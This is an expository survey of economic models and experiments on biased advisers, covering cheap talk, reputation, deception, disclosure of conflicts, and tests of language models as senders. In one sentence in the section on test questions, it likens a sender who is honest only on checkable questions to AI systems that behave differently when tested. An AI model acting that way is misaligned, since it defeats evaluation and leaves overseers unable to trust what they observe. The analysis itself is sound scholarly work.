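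Given evidence s, the decision maker's best estimate is ρs and the adviser's is ρs + (1 − ρ)μ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is more precise. The adviser therefore wants an action (1 − ρ)μ higher than she does, and he hides the same evidence as an adviser with a bias of that size. A decision maker who mistakes this honest difference of opinion for a conflict of interest will still interpret his silence correctly. However, more precise evidence shrinks the gap only when it comes from a difference of opinion.

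For example, suppose both sides believe the state has a variance of 1, the noise in the evidence also has a variance of 1, and μ is 0.4. Then ρ is 0.5 and the adviser's effective bias is 0.2. If there is a one-half chance that he has found evidence, he hides it when it falls between −0.88 and −0.08. The decision maker knows he may be hiding bad news when he says nothing, so she then chooses −0.04 instead of 0. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect.

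A difference of opinion also makes the adviser search harder for evidence, because he thinks the receiver is wrong and expects evidence to persuade her. He expects her action to be 0.4 away from the right one on average without evidence, and 0.2 away with it. If she could see whatever he found, the evidence would be worth 0.62 to him, of which 0.50 comes from reducing uncertainty and 0.12 from persuading her. An adviser who shared her opinion but had a bias of 0.4 would value it at only 0.50, because he would not expect it to move her in his direction. When the search is private, the adviser with a different opinion has even more reason to search, because he wants to avoid the unfavourable conclusion she would draw from his silence.

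Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker who can choose her adviser should pick one who disagrees with her at least a little. If the disagreement is slight, she loses almost nothing from the evidence he hides, and she gains more than that from his extra effort. They find that a slight difference in preferences, however, need not benefit her.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows, roughly, that when two people have different priors, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other closer to their own view. Suppose a man thinks a project has a 60 per cent chance of success and a woman thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. If they run a test that gives the right answer four times in five, he expects her estimate to rise to about 40 per cent on average. With a perfect test, he expects it to rise to 60 per cent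 on average. She expects her own estimate to stay at 30 per cent on average with either test.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study a sender who influences a receiver with a different prior by choosing which public experiment to run. They give conditions under which the sender gains from doing so for almost every pair of priors, even where he would gain nothing if their priors were the same.

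A sender can want the receiver to have more information even when he is less optimistic than she is. Suppose a project is worth 0, 1/2 or 1, the receiver thinks all three equally likely, and she invests her expected value, which is 0.50. The sender wants her to invest as much as possible. He gives the three values probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, so his expected value is 0.475. An experiment that reveals only whether the project is worth 1 would lead her to invest 1 or 0.25. He wants the experiment because he expects her to invest 0.55 on average after it, while she expects to invest 0.50 on average with or without it. Alonso and Câmara (2014), in *Persuading skeptics and reaffirming believers*, extend the analysis to a sender who does not know the receiver's prior.

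These persuasion results should not be applied to cheap talk in which the receiver misjudges the sender's bias. In the persuasion models, the sender commits to an experiment and cannot misreport its outcome, and the receiver interprets that outcome correctly given her own beliefs. In cheap talk, the sender chooses his message after seeing the state, and a receiver who misjudges his bias is wrong about which states lead him to send each message.

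### How people come to misjudge a source

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) study beliefs about sources in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. People in their model want to know a series of facts, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election, but they never learn the truth. They judge each news source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. That reasoning is noisy and may lean towards one political side, but everyone is certain that theirs does not lean.

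Small leanings can then distort trust a great deal. Measure the accuracy of a source, or of a person's reasoning, by its correlation with the truth, and measure its slant by its correlation with the part of the conservative position that has nothing to do with the truth. Take a woman whose own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.1 and a slant of 0.05. Her reasoning will agree with a source partly because both track the truth and partly because both lean the same way. She puts all the agreement down to accuracy, so after enough reports the accuracy she credits the source with is

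true accuracy + (0.05/0.1) × the source's slant.

Her own slant is tiny, but what counts is its size relative to her accuracy, and the ratio is one half.

She also misjudges the slant of her sources. Suppose conservative positions are no closer to the truth than liberal ones. She notices that her reasoning has a correlation of 0.05 with the conservative position. Because she is sure she does not lean either way, she infers that the conservative position has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. A neutral source, whose reports do not correlate with that position, therefore seems to her to lean liberal. The table applies this reasoning to four sources.

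| Source | True accuracy | True slant | Accuracy she credits it with | Slant she sees in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.35 |
| Leans her way | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Leans the other way | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.69 |
| Pure propaganda for her side | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The receiver thinks the source that leans her way is unbiased. If her own slant were 0.07 instead of 0.05, she would estimate the propaganda's accuracy at 0.7 and trust it more than the neutral source. Gentzkow and colleagues prove that this can happen, and that following politically diverse sources does not always prevent it and can make it worse.

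The result assumes the receiver is certain that her own reasoning is unbiased, though Gentzkow and colleagues show that it still holds if she allows for a small bias. They cite psychological studies in which people fail to notice their own biases or underestimate them. They also cite American survey figures from 2020, in which 75 per cent of conservative Republicans said they trusted Fox News and 77 per cent of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. The model would produce figures like these, but they would also arise if one of the two groups judged the channel correctly.

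In the main model, sources do not adjust their reports to how much people trust them, so the model explains where a wrong belief about bias may come from but not how a strategic sender would respond to it. Combined with the cheap-talk calculations, it suggests that people will tend to suspect neutral advisers, who could have told them everything, and to see little or no bias in advisers who share their leanings. Trusting such an adviser may help them if his bias is moderate. If it is large, they would be better off not listening, but they will have no warning of this because his advice agrees with their own reasoning.

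## Can the receiver learn the bias from the sender's record?

In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, people judge a source against their own reasoning because they never learn the facts. In practice, people often do learn the facts. An investor who buys on an analyst's advice sees what the share does next, and after some years she can compare many of his forecasts with the prices that followed and update her opinion of him. But the analyst knows she is checking his forecasts, and this affects what he says. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

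### An enemy who waits

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver who depends on a sender whose motives she does not know. The sender may be a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to hers. He becomes credible by being reliable, so even an enemy has a reason to be reliable for a while. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts, and describes when the sender benefits from exploiting his reputation.

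A two-round game is enough to show the problem. In each round the receiver chooses between two options, exactly one of which is right. Each is equally likely to be right, and the sender knows which one is. The receiver wins the stake if she chooses correctly and loses it otherwise. The stake is 1 in round one and k in round two. The sender is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose payoff is the negative of the receiver's. The receiver initially believes that the sender is a friend with probability p, which is above one half, and after round one she learns which option was right.

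Round two is the last, so the enemy lies in it. If he told the truth in round one, the receiver follows his advice in round two even though she knows an enemy would lie, because the advice is right with probability p. He then loses 1 in round one and wins k in round two, for a total of k − 1. If he lied in round one, he won 1 but exposed himself, so she ignores him and guesses in round two. Guessing gives each of them zero on average, so his total is 1. He therefore prefers to tell the truth in round one if k is more than 2.

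When k is above 2, both friends and enemies tell the truth in round one. A perfect record does not change the receiver's belief, since an enemy was as sure to produce it as a friend. When k is below 2, an enemy lies in round one, so a single true report proves that the sender is a friend. The table uses p = 0.8.

| Stake in round two | Enemy's report in round one | Reputation after a true report | Enemy's total gain | Gain as a share of both stakes |
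|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lie | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.9 | lie | 1 | 1 | 34% |
| 3 | truth | 0.8 | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | truth | 0.8 | 8 | 80% |

A more suspicious receiver learns a little more. Suppose p is 0.4 and k is 3. She would not follow the sender's advice in round two unless his reputation improved, so an enemy cannot simply wait until then to lie. In equilibrium he tells the truth in round one with probability two thirds. A true report raises his reputation from 0.4 to 0.5, just enough for her to be willing to trust him, and she then follows his advice in round two with probability two thirds.

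When there are more than two types of sender, a dishonest one can also choose which type to imitate. Pei (2023) finds that he prefers to imitate types who dislike lying and common types, because he needs fewer rounds to build a reputation for behaving like a common type.

In the laboratory experiment in Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, one round counted for more than the others. About a quarter of the time, malevolent senders told the truth until that round and then lied, which earned more than the other strategies observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie were not cautious in the key round. This differs from the standard equilibrium prediction, and Ettinger and Jehiel explain it with a model in which three quarters of the subjects reason coarsely.

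### Lies that look like mistakes

In the two-round example, a lie always reveals the enemy because an informed friend is never wrong, but real advisers often make honest mistakes. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to senders, such as insiders and market gurus, whose private information is noisy. They found that an opportunist can then manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is one.

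Suppose the sender's information is right three times in four. A friend who passes it on is wrong a quarter of the time, and an enemy who reverses it is wrong three quarters of the time. If the receiver starts with a belief of 0.8 that the sender is a friend, a wrong report lowers it to 0.57. That is still more than one half, so she follows his advice in round two as well. The enemy therefore loses nothing by lying in round one, and he lies in both rounds however large the second stake is.

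If the sender kept lying like that, the receiver would soon notice. A second wrong report would lower her belief that he is a friend to 0.31, and she would stop listening. In a longer relationship he has to lie less often. An enemy who lies one time in ten is right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a friend. It takes about 300 reports for that gap to reach two standard errors, and few investors have that many comparable forecasts from the same person.

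Benabou and Laroque conclude that when nobody can easily check whether insiders are telling the truth, limits on their trading may be needed to keep false information out of prices. These limits reduce what an insider can gain from lying, so they don't depend on anyone detecting the lie.

### Aligned advisers who hold back

Both of these models assume that an aligned adviser always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let the aligned adviser choose what to say too, and found that he may lie to look aligned. Morris's example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she tells a policy maker this, he will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. So she may recommend affirmative action anyway.

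In the model, the state is 0 or 1 with equal odds, and the adviser receives a signal that is right with a known probability. The receiver's best action is her probability that the state is 1. A biased adviser always wants the highest action. After acting, the receiver sees the true state and updates the adviser's reputation. The two then play a second round.

The second round is the last, so an aligned adviser reports his signal and a biased one always says "1". If the signal is right three times in four, the receiver's action after "1" is 0.58 when the adviser's reputation is 0.5, and 0.75 when she is sure he is aligned. An aligned adviser therefore wants a good reputation only so that she will believe him later.

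Now suppose that in round one the aligned adviser also reports honestly and the biased one always says "1". The adviser's reputation starts at 0.5 and rises to 1 if he says "0". If he says "1", it falls to 0.20 when he is wrong and to 0.43 when he is right. It falls even when he is right because a biased adviser always says "1", whereas an aligned one says it only when his signal points that way. Morris proves that in every informative equilibrium "0" raises the adviser's reputation and "1" lowers it, whatever the state is.

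An aligned adviser who has seen a 1 therefore has to choose between a better decision in the first round and more influence in the second. Morris proves that if the second decision is important enough compared with the first, the adviser conveys no information in the first round. With the numbers above, and a biased adviser who cares equally about both rounds, honest reporting is an equilibrium as long as the second decision matters to the aligned adviser less than about twelve times as much as the first. Above that limit, the only equilibrium is babbling.

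Communication fails completely because the aligned adviser's greater keenness to set himself apart leads both types to say the same thing. Suppose he often says "0" after seeing a 1. The receiver then learns less from "0", so saying it falsely does less damage and becomes more tempting. Meanwhile, "1" becomes a stronger sign of bias and hurts the biased adviser more, so he starts to say "0" as well.

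This happens only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the harm. But a longer relationship doesn't reliably solve the problem. Morris gives an example of an infinitely repeated version in which honest reporting can fail even when the aligned adviser is extremely patient.

The result also depends on the receiver knowing which way a biased adviser leans. An enemy in Sobel's model wants her to be wrong but favours neither answer, so an honest "1" does not make an adviser look like an enemy, and an aligned adviser can always tell the truth. He can also be honest if there are only two possible signals and biased advisers are equally likely to lean either way. With more signals, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle, since any strong opinion would look like bias. The result also fails if the adviser's information is exact or if he can later prove what he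 knew, because the receiver can then treat any false report as proof of bias.

### Where an analyst's lies show up

The repeated version of Wang's analyst model suggests looking at the analyst's ratings of the poorest shares. In a single meeting, the biased analyst always sends the top message. When he expects to be consulted again, Wang finds, he rates all but the poorest shares as an unbiased analyst would, and sometimes gives one of the poorest the top rating. If any lie will ruin his reputation, he may as well tell the most profitable one, and he gains most from lying when the truth is bad. He inflates only some of the poor ratings, because if he inflated them all, a poor rating would prove that an analyst was unbiased, and he would be tempted to issue one.

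An investor who graded a biased analyst on all his ratings would therefore average a few lies with many honest ratings. She would do better to look only at how his top picks performed. Wang tested this by treating analysts at a firm's lead underwriter as the biased type. Their "Strong Buy" recommendations did worse than other analysts', while their other recommendations showed no significant difference. The gap was also wider for firms on which analysts' forecasts disagreed more, consistent with the model's prediction that it widens when values are more uncertain.

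Morgan and Stocken's one-meeting model predicts differences in every category, so the evidence on this point favours Wang, but it does not establish that reputation is the cause. Iskoz had earlier found a similar pattern and attributed it to analysts' errors of judgement, though Wang notes that Iskoz did not test that explanation directly. The theory also stops predicting the leap to the top if senders can have any of a continuous range of biases.

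### When endless messages settle nothing

So far the receiver has seen the outcome of one decision before making the next. A voter or a patient may have to decide only once, after hearing many messages, with no outcome to check them against. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, show that the receiver may then not learn the truth even from infinitely many messages.

In Cheng and Hsiaw's model, the state is 0 or 1 and stays fixed. The sender receives one noisy signal after another and sends a message after each. Suppose the signals are right 75 per cent of the time. If the sender is honest and the state is 1, three quarters of the messages will be "1". But a malevolent sender, who wants receivers to get it wrong, can report the opposite of every signal, and if the state is 0, three quarters of his messages will be "1" too. The receiver learns that she faces either an honest sender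 in state 1 or a malevolent one in state 0, but she cannot learn which from further messages. Cheng and Hsiaw call this a mirroring equilibrium.

If the receiver began with a probability of 0.8 that the sender was honest, and thought both states equally likely, she ends with a probability of 0.8 that the state is 1. She would have reached the same probability after a single message from a sender who knew the state exactly. A neighbour who began with 0.3 ends with 0.3 and does the opposite of what the messages suggest. Both have reasoned correctly from the same messages, and more messages will not end their disagreement.

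A sender who wants everyone to believe in state 1, whatever the truth, instead ignores his signals and sends "1" at random three quarters of the time, imitating an honest sender in state 1. If the receiver's trust in the sender again starts at 0.8, a record with 75 per cent "1"s raises her probability of state 1 from 0.50 to 0.83 and lowers her trust to 0.67. A record with 25 per cent "1"s could come only from an honest sender in state 0, so she learns both the state and the sender's type. As in the one-meeting game, she can believe news that a biased sender would not want her to hear.

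Cheng and Hsiaw prove that equilibria of this kind exist whenever exactly one of the two possible sender types is good. More generally, the receiver is sure to learn the state only if no type sends pure noise and no type's messages in one state match another type's in the other state. Lies that produce neither of these patterns do no lasting harm, because the receiver works out what they mean.

Letting receivers pay to check the facts before they act doesn't help much, because only some will pay and the sender's incentives stay the same. Some may also pay for checks they did not need, so receivers are not necessarily better off overall. A sender's concern for his reputation can make honest reporting possible where it was not before, but it can also leave babbling as the only equilibrium. Cheng and Hsiaw find cases in which a policy maker who wants to protect receivers would allow the sender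 one message or none, because unlimited messages make it easier for a bad sender to convince people.

### Good advice now or knowledge of the adviser

A receiver who gets honest reports from every type of sender makes good decisions but learns nothing about who is biased. In the two-round example with a second stake of 9, an enemy tells the truth in round one, so the receiver wins 1 and then loses 9. She would have done much better if he had lied in round one, because she would have lost 1 and then, on average, nothing more. She does equally well either way when the second stake is 2. This is also the stake at which the enemy switches from lying to telling the truth in round one, because in this game his gains are her losses.

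Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, study the same trade-off for an expert whose ability and bias are both unknown. If every expert reports truthfully, the receiver learns who is well informed by comparing their reports with the outcome, but she learns nothing about bias, because biased and unbiased experts behave identically. If biased experts sometimes push their favourite option, she makes worse decisions today, but they are wrong more often and she can replace them. Pavesi and Scotti find that she may prefer this if later decisions matter enough to her. They also find that the biased experts' misreporting helps her choose later advisers when most experts are competent, because she then has little to learn about ability.

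They also find that uncertainty about ability can prevent the breakdown of communication in Morris's model. An informative equilibrium always exists when experts care a great deal about their reputation and part of that reputation is for being well informed. Complete breakdown therefore looks less likely in professions where clients care about skill as well as motives, though advice may still be partly distorted. In one of their equilibria, patients follow a doctor's advice but never return to a doctor who recommends a treatment that earns the doctor money. Unbiased doctors then never recommend it, even to patients who need it.

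Morris identifies three effects of letting the receiver judge an adviser by his past advice. Biased advisers may give less biased advice, the receiver learns something about whom to trust, and aligned advisers may withhold information. In the example where the signal is right three times in four and the biased adviser always says "1", only the second effect occurs as long as aligned advisers remain honest. The first-round record then makes second-round advice about a fifth more valuable to the receiver, measured by how much it reduces her expected loss. If the second decision is more than twelve times as important as the first, she learns nothing in round one about the state or the adviser.

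*Learning about analysts* (Rüdiger and Vigier, 2019) studies a related problem in which traders are unsure of an analyst's competence, not her bias. Nobody ever observes the asset's true value, so traders can judge the analyst only by how other traders respond to her, and her advice influences those trades. An incompetent analyst can sometimes avoid detection forever, but if the asset's value is fixed, she can do so only by giving recommendations informative enough for the market to learn that value. In equilibrium, the market therefore learns either the asset's value or whether the analyst is competent.

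### What would make a record informative

An extension of the two-round example shows that the receiver needs, among other things, to see outcomes. Suppose that after round one she finds out which option was right only with probability s. An enemy who lies in round one now expects to get 1 + (1 − s)k, because she still trusts him if she does not find out. He prefers to be honest in round one only if sk is more than 2. With k = 3 and s = 0.5, he lies in round one, and again in round two if she has not caught him. His expected gain is 2.5, compared with 2 if he is honest in round one. She learns his type half the time, but only after he has won the first stake.

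How fast the stakes grow also matters. Suppose there are many rounds and the receiver always sees the outcome. An enemy who tells the truth until some round and then lies gains that round's stake minus the sum of the earlier ones. If no stake is more than double the one before, he never gains more by waiting than by lying in round one. For example, if the stakes double over ten rounds from 1 to 512, they total 1,023 and he can gain only 1. If the first nine stakes are 1 each and the last is 1,014, the total is the same, but he can gain 1,005 by lying only in the last round. A bank is therefore much safer raising a new adviser's trading limit gradually than giving him small jobs for years and then a very large one. This reasoning assumes that the sender's information is exact. If he makes honest mistakes, a lie no longer exposes him for certain, and the receiver needs many more rounds.

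The receiver can also test the sender with questions whose answers she already knows. Suppose she has one important decision, with stake k, and places it at random among T test questions that look the same to him. An enemy who lies on the first question has one chance in T + 1 of hitting the real one, so his expected gain is k/(T + 1). Waiting is worse for him, because he may answer the real question honestly. With nine tests, he expects to gain k/10 by lying at once, and nine times in ten she catches him before she makes the real decision.

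None of this works if the sender can tell the tests from the real question. He will then answer every test truthfully, build a perfect record, and gain the full k. Hiding the stakes from him helps in a similar way. In the two-round game, if the stakes are 1 and 9 and the sender does not know which comes first, he expects 5 from each round and has no reason to wait, so he lies immediately and gains 5 on average instead of 8. But the receiver most needs advice on questions she can't answer herself, and these may look different from the ones she can. A sender who notices the difference can be honest wherever she is able to check. Overseers have the same worry about AI systems that behave differently when tested.

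## How well do people and language models handle biased advice?

Economists have studied share prices and trades to see whether investors correct for an adviser's bias, and economists and psychologists have tested whether players do so in laboratory games. In 2026 researchers also tested language models as senders and as receivers. In most laboratory games the experimenter shows the receiver the sender's payoffs, so she knows his bias. Investors have to guess it, and few experiments hide it on purpose. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

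### Investors who have to guess

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2003), in *Are small investors naïve?*, compared how large and small traders on the New York Stock Exchange reacted to analysts' recommendations between 1993 and 2002. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's bank had helped to underwrite the recommended firm's first share issue in the past five years, or a later issue in the past two. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions, and excluded those in between to reduce misclassification. They also worked out whether the buyer or the seller in each trade had wanted immediate execution, and used an unusual surplus of such buyers as a measure of pressure to buy.

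Large and small traders both bought after "buy" and "strong buy" recommendations from unaffiliated analysts. When the same recommendations came from affiliated analysts, large traders did not trade unusually, but small traders bought just as eagerly. They lost by doing so, because over every period from three months to five years, the shares that affiliated analysts recommended did worse than those that unaffiliated analysts recommended.

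Malmendier and Shanthikumar give several reasons to doubt that small traders follow affiliated analysts simply because they don't know which analysts are affiliated, which takes time to find out. If that were the only reason, small traders would react to the average recommendation no more strongly than large traders do, but they react more strongly. They could also have favoured analysts at brokerages with no investment-banking business, which advertise the fact, but they gave those analysts no special attention. Only the analyst scandals of 2001 and 2002 seem to have weakened their response to affiliated analysts.

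At least some small traders seem to have changed their behaviour after the lawsuits and press coverage. Credulous traders would have gone on taking recommendations literally after the scandals, so these traders probably had a wrong belief about the bias, which only very conspicuous evidence corrected. The case for this is not conclusive, because the 2003 draft is preliminary and an institution that splits a large order into small pieces looks like many individual traders.

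Blanes i Vidal found that the market as a whole handles biased advice much better. He used a large database of earnings forecasts to test his prediction that investors react more to bad news than to good news. When an analyst forecast earnings 10 cents per share above the consensus, actual earnings were only 2 cents above it on average. When the forecast was 10 cents below the consensus, earnings were 13 cents below. Share prices rose by 0.15 per cent on the day of the good forecast and fell by 0.7 per cent on the day of the bad one.

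These figures allow a rough check on whether investors discounted good news by the right amount. If prices respond to genuine earnings news at the same rate in both directions, and a shortfall of 13 cents lowers the price by 0.7 per cent, then a gain of 2 cents should raise it by about 0.11 per cent. Investors who took the good forecast literally would have raised it by 0.54 per cent. The actual rise was 0.15 per cent, so on this assumption investors discounted about nine tenths of the exaggeration.

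Investors also seem to have paid attention to an analyst's record. Blanes i Vidal treated an analyst as suspect if most of his past forecasts had been above the actual earnings. When an analyst forecast 10 cents of good news, the share price did not rise if he was suspect, but rose by 0.27 per cent if he was not. These data can't distinguish an analyst who is sincerely too optimistic from one who is protecting a banking deal, but an investor should discount the forecasts of both.

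The two studies can both be right because prices mostly reflect what large traders do. Blanes i Vidal cites exchange figures for May 2000 showing that institutions accounted for 64 per cent of orders and individuals for 4 per cent. Prices can therefore adjust almost correctly for biased advice while small investors lose money by following it.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that recommendations were more inflated for shares that more analysts covered, and Blanes i Vidal found more bias in forecasts for large companies with many analysts. These correlations do not show that competition makes analysts more biased, because large companies are also the most valuable banking clients. They suggest, however, that competition does little to protect people from biased advice when all the advisers are biased in the same direction.

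### Games in which the receiver knows the bias

In laboratory tests of the standard game, both players usually know how far their interests differ. Hasani Balyani and colleagues summarise two patterns that Cai and Wang (2006) reported in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* and that other experiments share. Senders convey less information as the bias grows, as the theory predicts, but at a given bias they convey more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Real receivers can therefore learn more than the partition equilibria suggest, because some senders tell the truth even when doing so is against their interest.

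The usual explanation for overcommunication is that people dislike lying. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2017) cites several experiments in which subjects overcommunicate, and another in which researchers found signs of this dislike in senders' pupil dilation. The explanation fits the models in which some senders are always honest, but it doesn't settle how receivers reason. In *Cheap talk and honesty*, Fries registered an experiment for 2025 to distinguish between possible accounts of that reasoning. A receiver guesses a secret number with advice from a sender whose incentives differ from hers. The design varies whether the sender has any information to give and how hard it is for the receiver to work out a sophisticated response.

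Senders can also be less honest than you would expect from their payoffs. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues, in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, ran games in which the two sides' interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes coincided, and some senders deceived the receiver even when they coincided. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that these senders did not want the receiver to earn more than they did.

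Announcing the payoffs in an experiment does not fully reveal a sender's bias, because each sender also has private feelings about lying and fairness. These feelings can move his reports in either direction, and the receiver knows only roughly how common they are. So even experiments meant to have a known bias contain some of the uncertainty that Morgan and Stocken studied.

### What happens when advisers declare a conflict

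Experiments on disclosure compare receivers who are told about the sender's bias with receivers who are not. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Advisers with better information suggested a value to each estimator. Some advisers earned the same amount as their estimator, while others earned money only if the estimator guessed too high. Some advisers in this second group disclosed the conflict in a handwritten note, and the rest did not mention it.

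Loewenstein, Cain and Sah recount in *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) that advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed a conflict of interest. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so advisers earned more with disclosure and estimators earned less. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the same pattern when people estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh with help from better-informed advisers.

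Disclosure can also harm the receiver in the cheap-talk model, but there she discounts the advice correctly and is worse off because the sender becomes vaguer. The sender is often worse off too, whereas the advisers in these experiments gained.

Loewenstein and colleagues find it puzzling that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure, since an adviser who gains from a higher estimate already has every reason to exaggerate as much as he can before it. The model of credulous receivers explains the increase for an adviser with a moderate bias, who doubles his exaggeration if disclosure halves the share of receivers who believe him. But the advisers in the coin-jar experiment always gained from a higher estimate, so something else must have held them back before disclosure, such as a dislike of cheating someone who trusts them.

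A follow-up experiment supports this idea. People judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it, perhaps because they felt that the recipient had been warned. In another follow-up, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected an obvious exaggeration to backfire. The receiver therefore also has to guess how the adviser responded to disclosure.

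Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make people more likely to take advice that they trust less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2010) had advisers recommend one of two dice to a chooser, who would win a prize that depended on the roll. Die A's prizes were worth more than twice as much as die B's on average, and about 92 per cent of people in a pilot test preferred die A. Some advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, 52 per cent followed the advice when they did not know about the conflict, and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it.

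The choosers who read the disclosure said that they trusted the advice less, but also that they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort at turning him down, since a refusal would have looked like an accusation. The effect shrank when an outside source told choosers about the conflict privately, when they could choose in private, and when they had time to think before choosing. The cheap-talk models include none of this, because their receiver cares only about matching her action to the state. Requiring advisers to disclose a conflict face to face may therefore work less well than having a third party disclose it.

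People took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, with or without disclosure of the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an unconflicted adviser, but only if they heard both at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased.

People do take motives into account in some settings. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how watchful language models are about attempts to influence them, also reviews the evidence on people. People find scientific research less credible once they learn that it had private funding. In some experiments, a model of a listener who uses Bayesian reasoning about the adviser's motives best describes how much weight people give to advice. In other studies, listeners fail to guard against a speaker who has anticipated their reasoning, which resembles the estimators' mistake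 with the coin jar.

### Hiding the bias on purpose

Chung and Harbaugh tested both a known and an uncertain bias in one experiment, with 80 students at Indiana University in four sessions. In each round, one of two projects, A or B, was worth $10 to a client and the other was worth nothing. An adviser knew which was which and recommended one. The client could take either project or an alternative of her own, worth a random amount between $0 and $10. The adviser earned nothing if she took the alternative.

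An unbiased adviser earned $8 if the client took either project. A biased one earned $10 for A and $5 for B. Clients first met advisers they knew to be unbiased, then advisers they knew to be biased. In the third treatment, each adviser was equally likely to be biased or unbiased, and the client knew these odds but not the adviser's type, as in Morgan and Stocken's model. Each treatment lasted ten rounds, and the table gives the results for the last five.

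| | Client knows he is unbiased | Client knows he favours A | Client unsure: biased adviser | Client unsure: unbiased adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends A when B is better | 11% | 41% | 56% | 13% |
| Recommends B when A is better | 10% | 13% | 19% | 51% |
| Client accepts a recommendation of A | 81% | 45% | 52% | 52% |
| Client accepts a recommendation of B | 76% | 77% | 72% | 72% |

When clients were unsure of the bias, biased advisers lied more in favour of A, while unbiased advisers recommended B in half the cases where A was better, because recommending A would have made them look biased. In Morris's model, advisers do this to protect their future influence, but here the motive was immediate, since a suspicious client was more likely to walk away. At first, unbiased advisers did not see the advantage of recommending B, but they learned it over the ten rounds.

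Advisers still lied much less than their payoffs would suggest. If they had cared only about money, in theory the biased adviser would always have recommended A, whether or not the client knew his bias. When she did not know it, the unbiased adviser would always have recommended B, and the advice would have been worthless. In fact, recommendations were right about 73 per cent of the time when the client knew the adviser's bias and 66 per cent when she did not. Advisers varied a great deal. When lying paid, seven of the 40 lied at least 80 per cent of the time, and eight lied less than 20 per cent of the time.

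Knowing the sender's bias helped the client. When the two types of sender are equally common, the recommendation is right about 81 per cent of the time if she knows which type she has met, compared with 66 per cent if she doesn't. A client who made the best use of the advice could expect to earn about $8.35 per round if she knew the type and $7.18 if she didn't. This agrees with the earlier result that disclosure helps when some senders are aligned with the receiver and the rest are strongly biased.

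This result probably differs from that of the coin-jar experiment because the receivers knew different things when the bias was hidden. The clients knew that half of the advisers were biased, and their suspicion distorted the advice of honest advisers. The estimators had heard nothing about a conflict of interest. They were closer to receivers who wrongly believe that the sender is unbiased, and an adviser may exaggerate less to someone who trusts him.

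Clients accepted some advice too rarely and other advice too often. When they knew that an adviser favoured A, they accepted a recommendation of A in 45 per cent of cases, but should have accepted it in 68 per cent, which is how often it was right. When they were unsure of his bias, they accepted a recommendation of B in 72 per cent of cases, but should have accepted it in 66 per cent. They seem to have understood that a recommendation of A was suspect, but not that an honest adviser might recommend B to look honest. Risk aversion could explain why they accepted too little advice in general, but not why they accepted B too often.

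Even so, clients benefited from listening to the advisers. They earned $27.42 on average over the experiment. They would have earned about $20 if they had ignored the advice and $30.06 if they had responded to it as well as possible, so they obtained about three quarters of the possible gain.

The statistical evidence is limited because there were only four sessions. Chung and Harbaugh treat each session as one observation, so their main test cannot give a p-value below 1/16. Lying rates changed in the predicted direction in every session. However, every session used the same order of treatments, so biased advisers may have lied more in the third treatment because they had practised in the second. That would make hiding the bias look more harmful than it is.

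A final treatment showed that an adviser may mislead a client even when she knows he is unbiased. When A could be worth $10 to the client but B only $5, advisers who were paid the same for either option recommended A in 62 per cent of the cases in which B was better. They expected the client to take A more readily, and they wanted their advice followed even though they had no stake in which option she chose.

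### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the sender's role in the standard game and logged 39,569 messages. Each prompt stated the true state, the bias b (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12) and both sides' payoffs, and asked for one short message. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff, others stressed honesty, and others did neither, but the wording made almost no difference.

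The models mostly reported the state plus their bias. A model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.50 would typically report 0.62. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. The study measures how much the messages reveal by dividing the scale into 20 equal parts and calculating the share of uncertainty about which part holds the state that a message removes. This normalized information is 1 under full revelation and 0 under babbling. The table's averages exclude Llama 3.3, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.

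| Bias | Information in the models' messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium | Receiver's loss if she believes a report of x + b | Her loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 |
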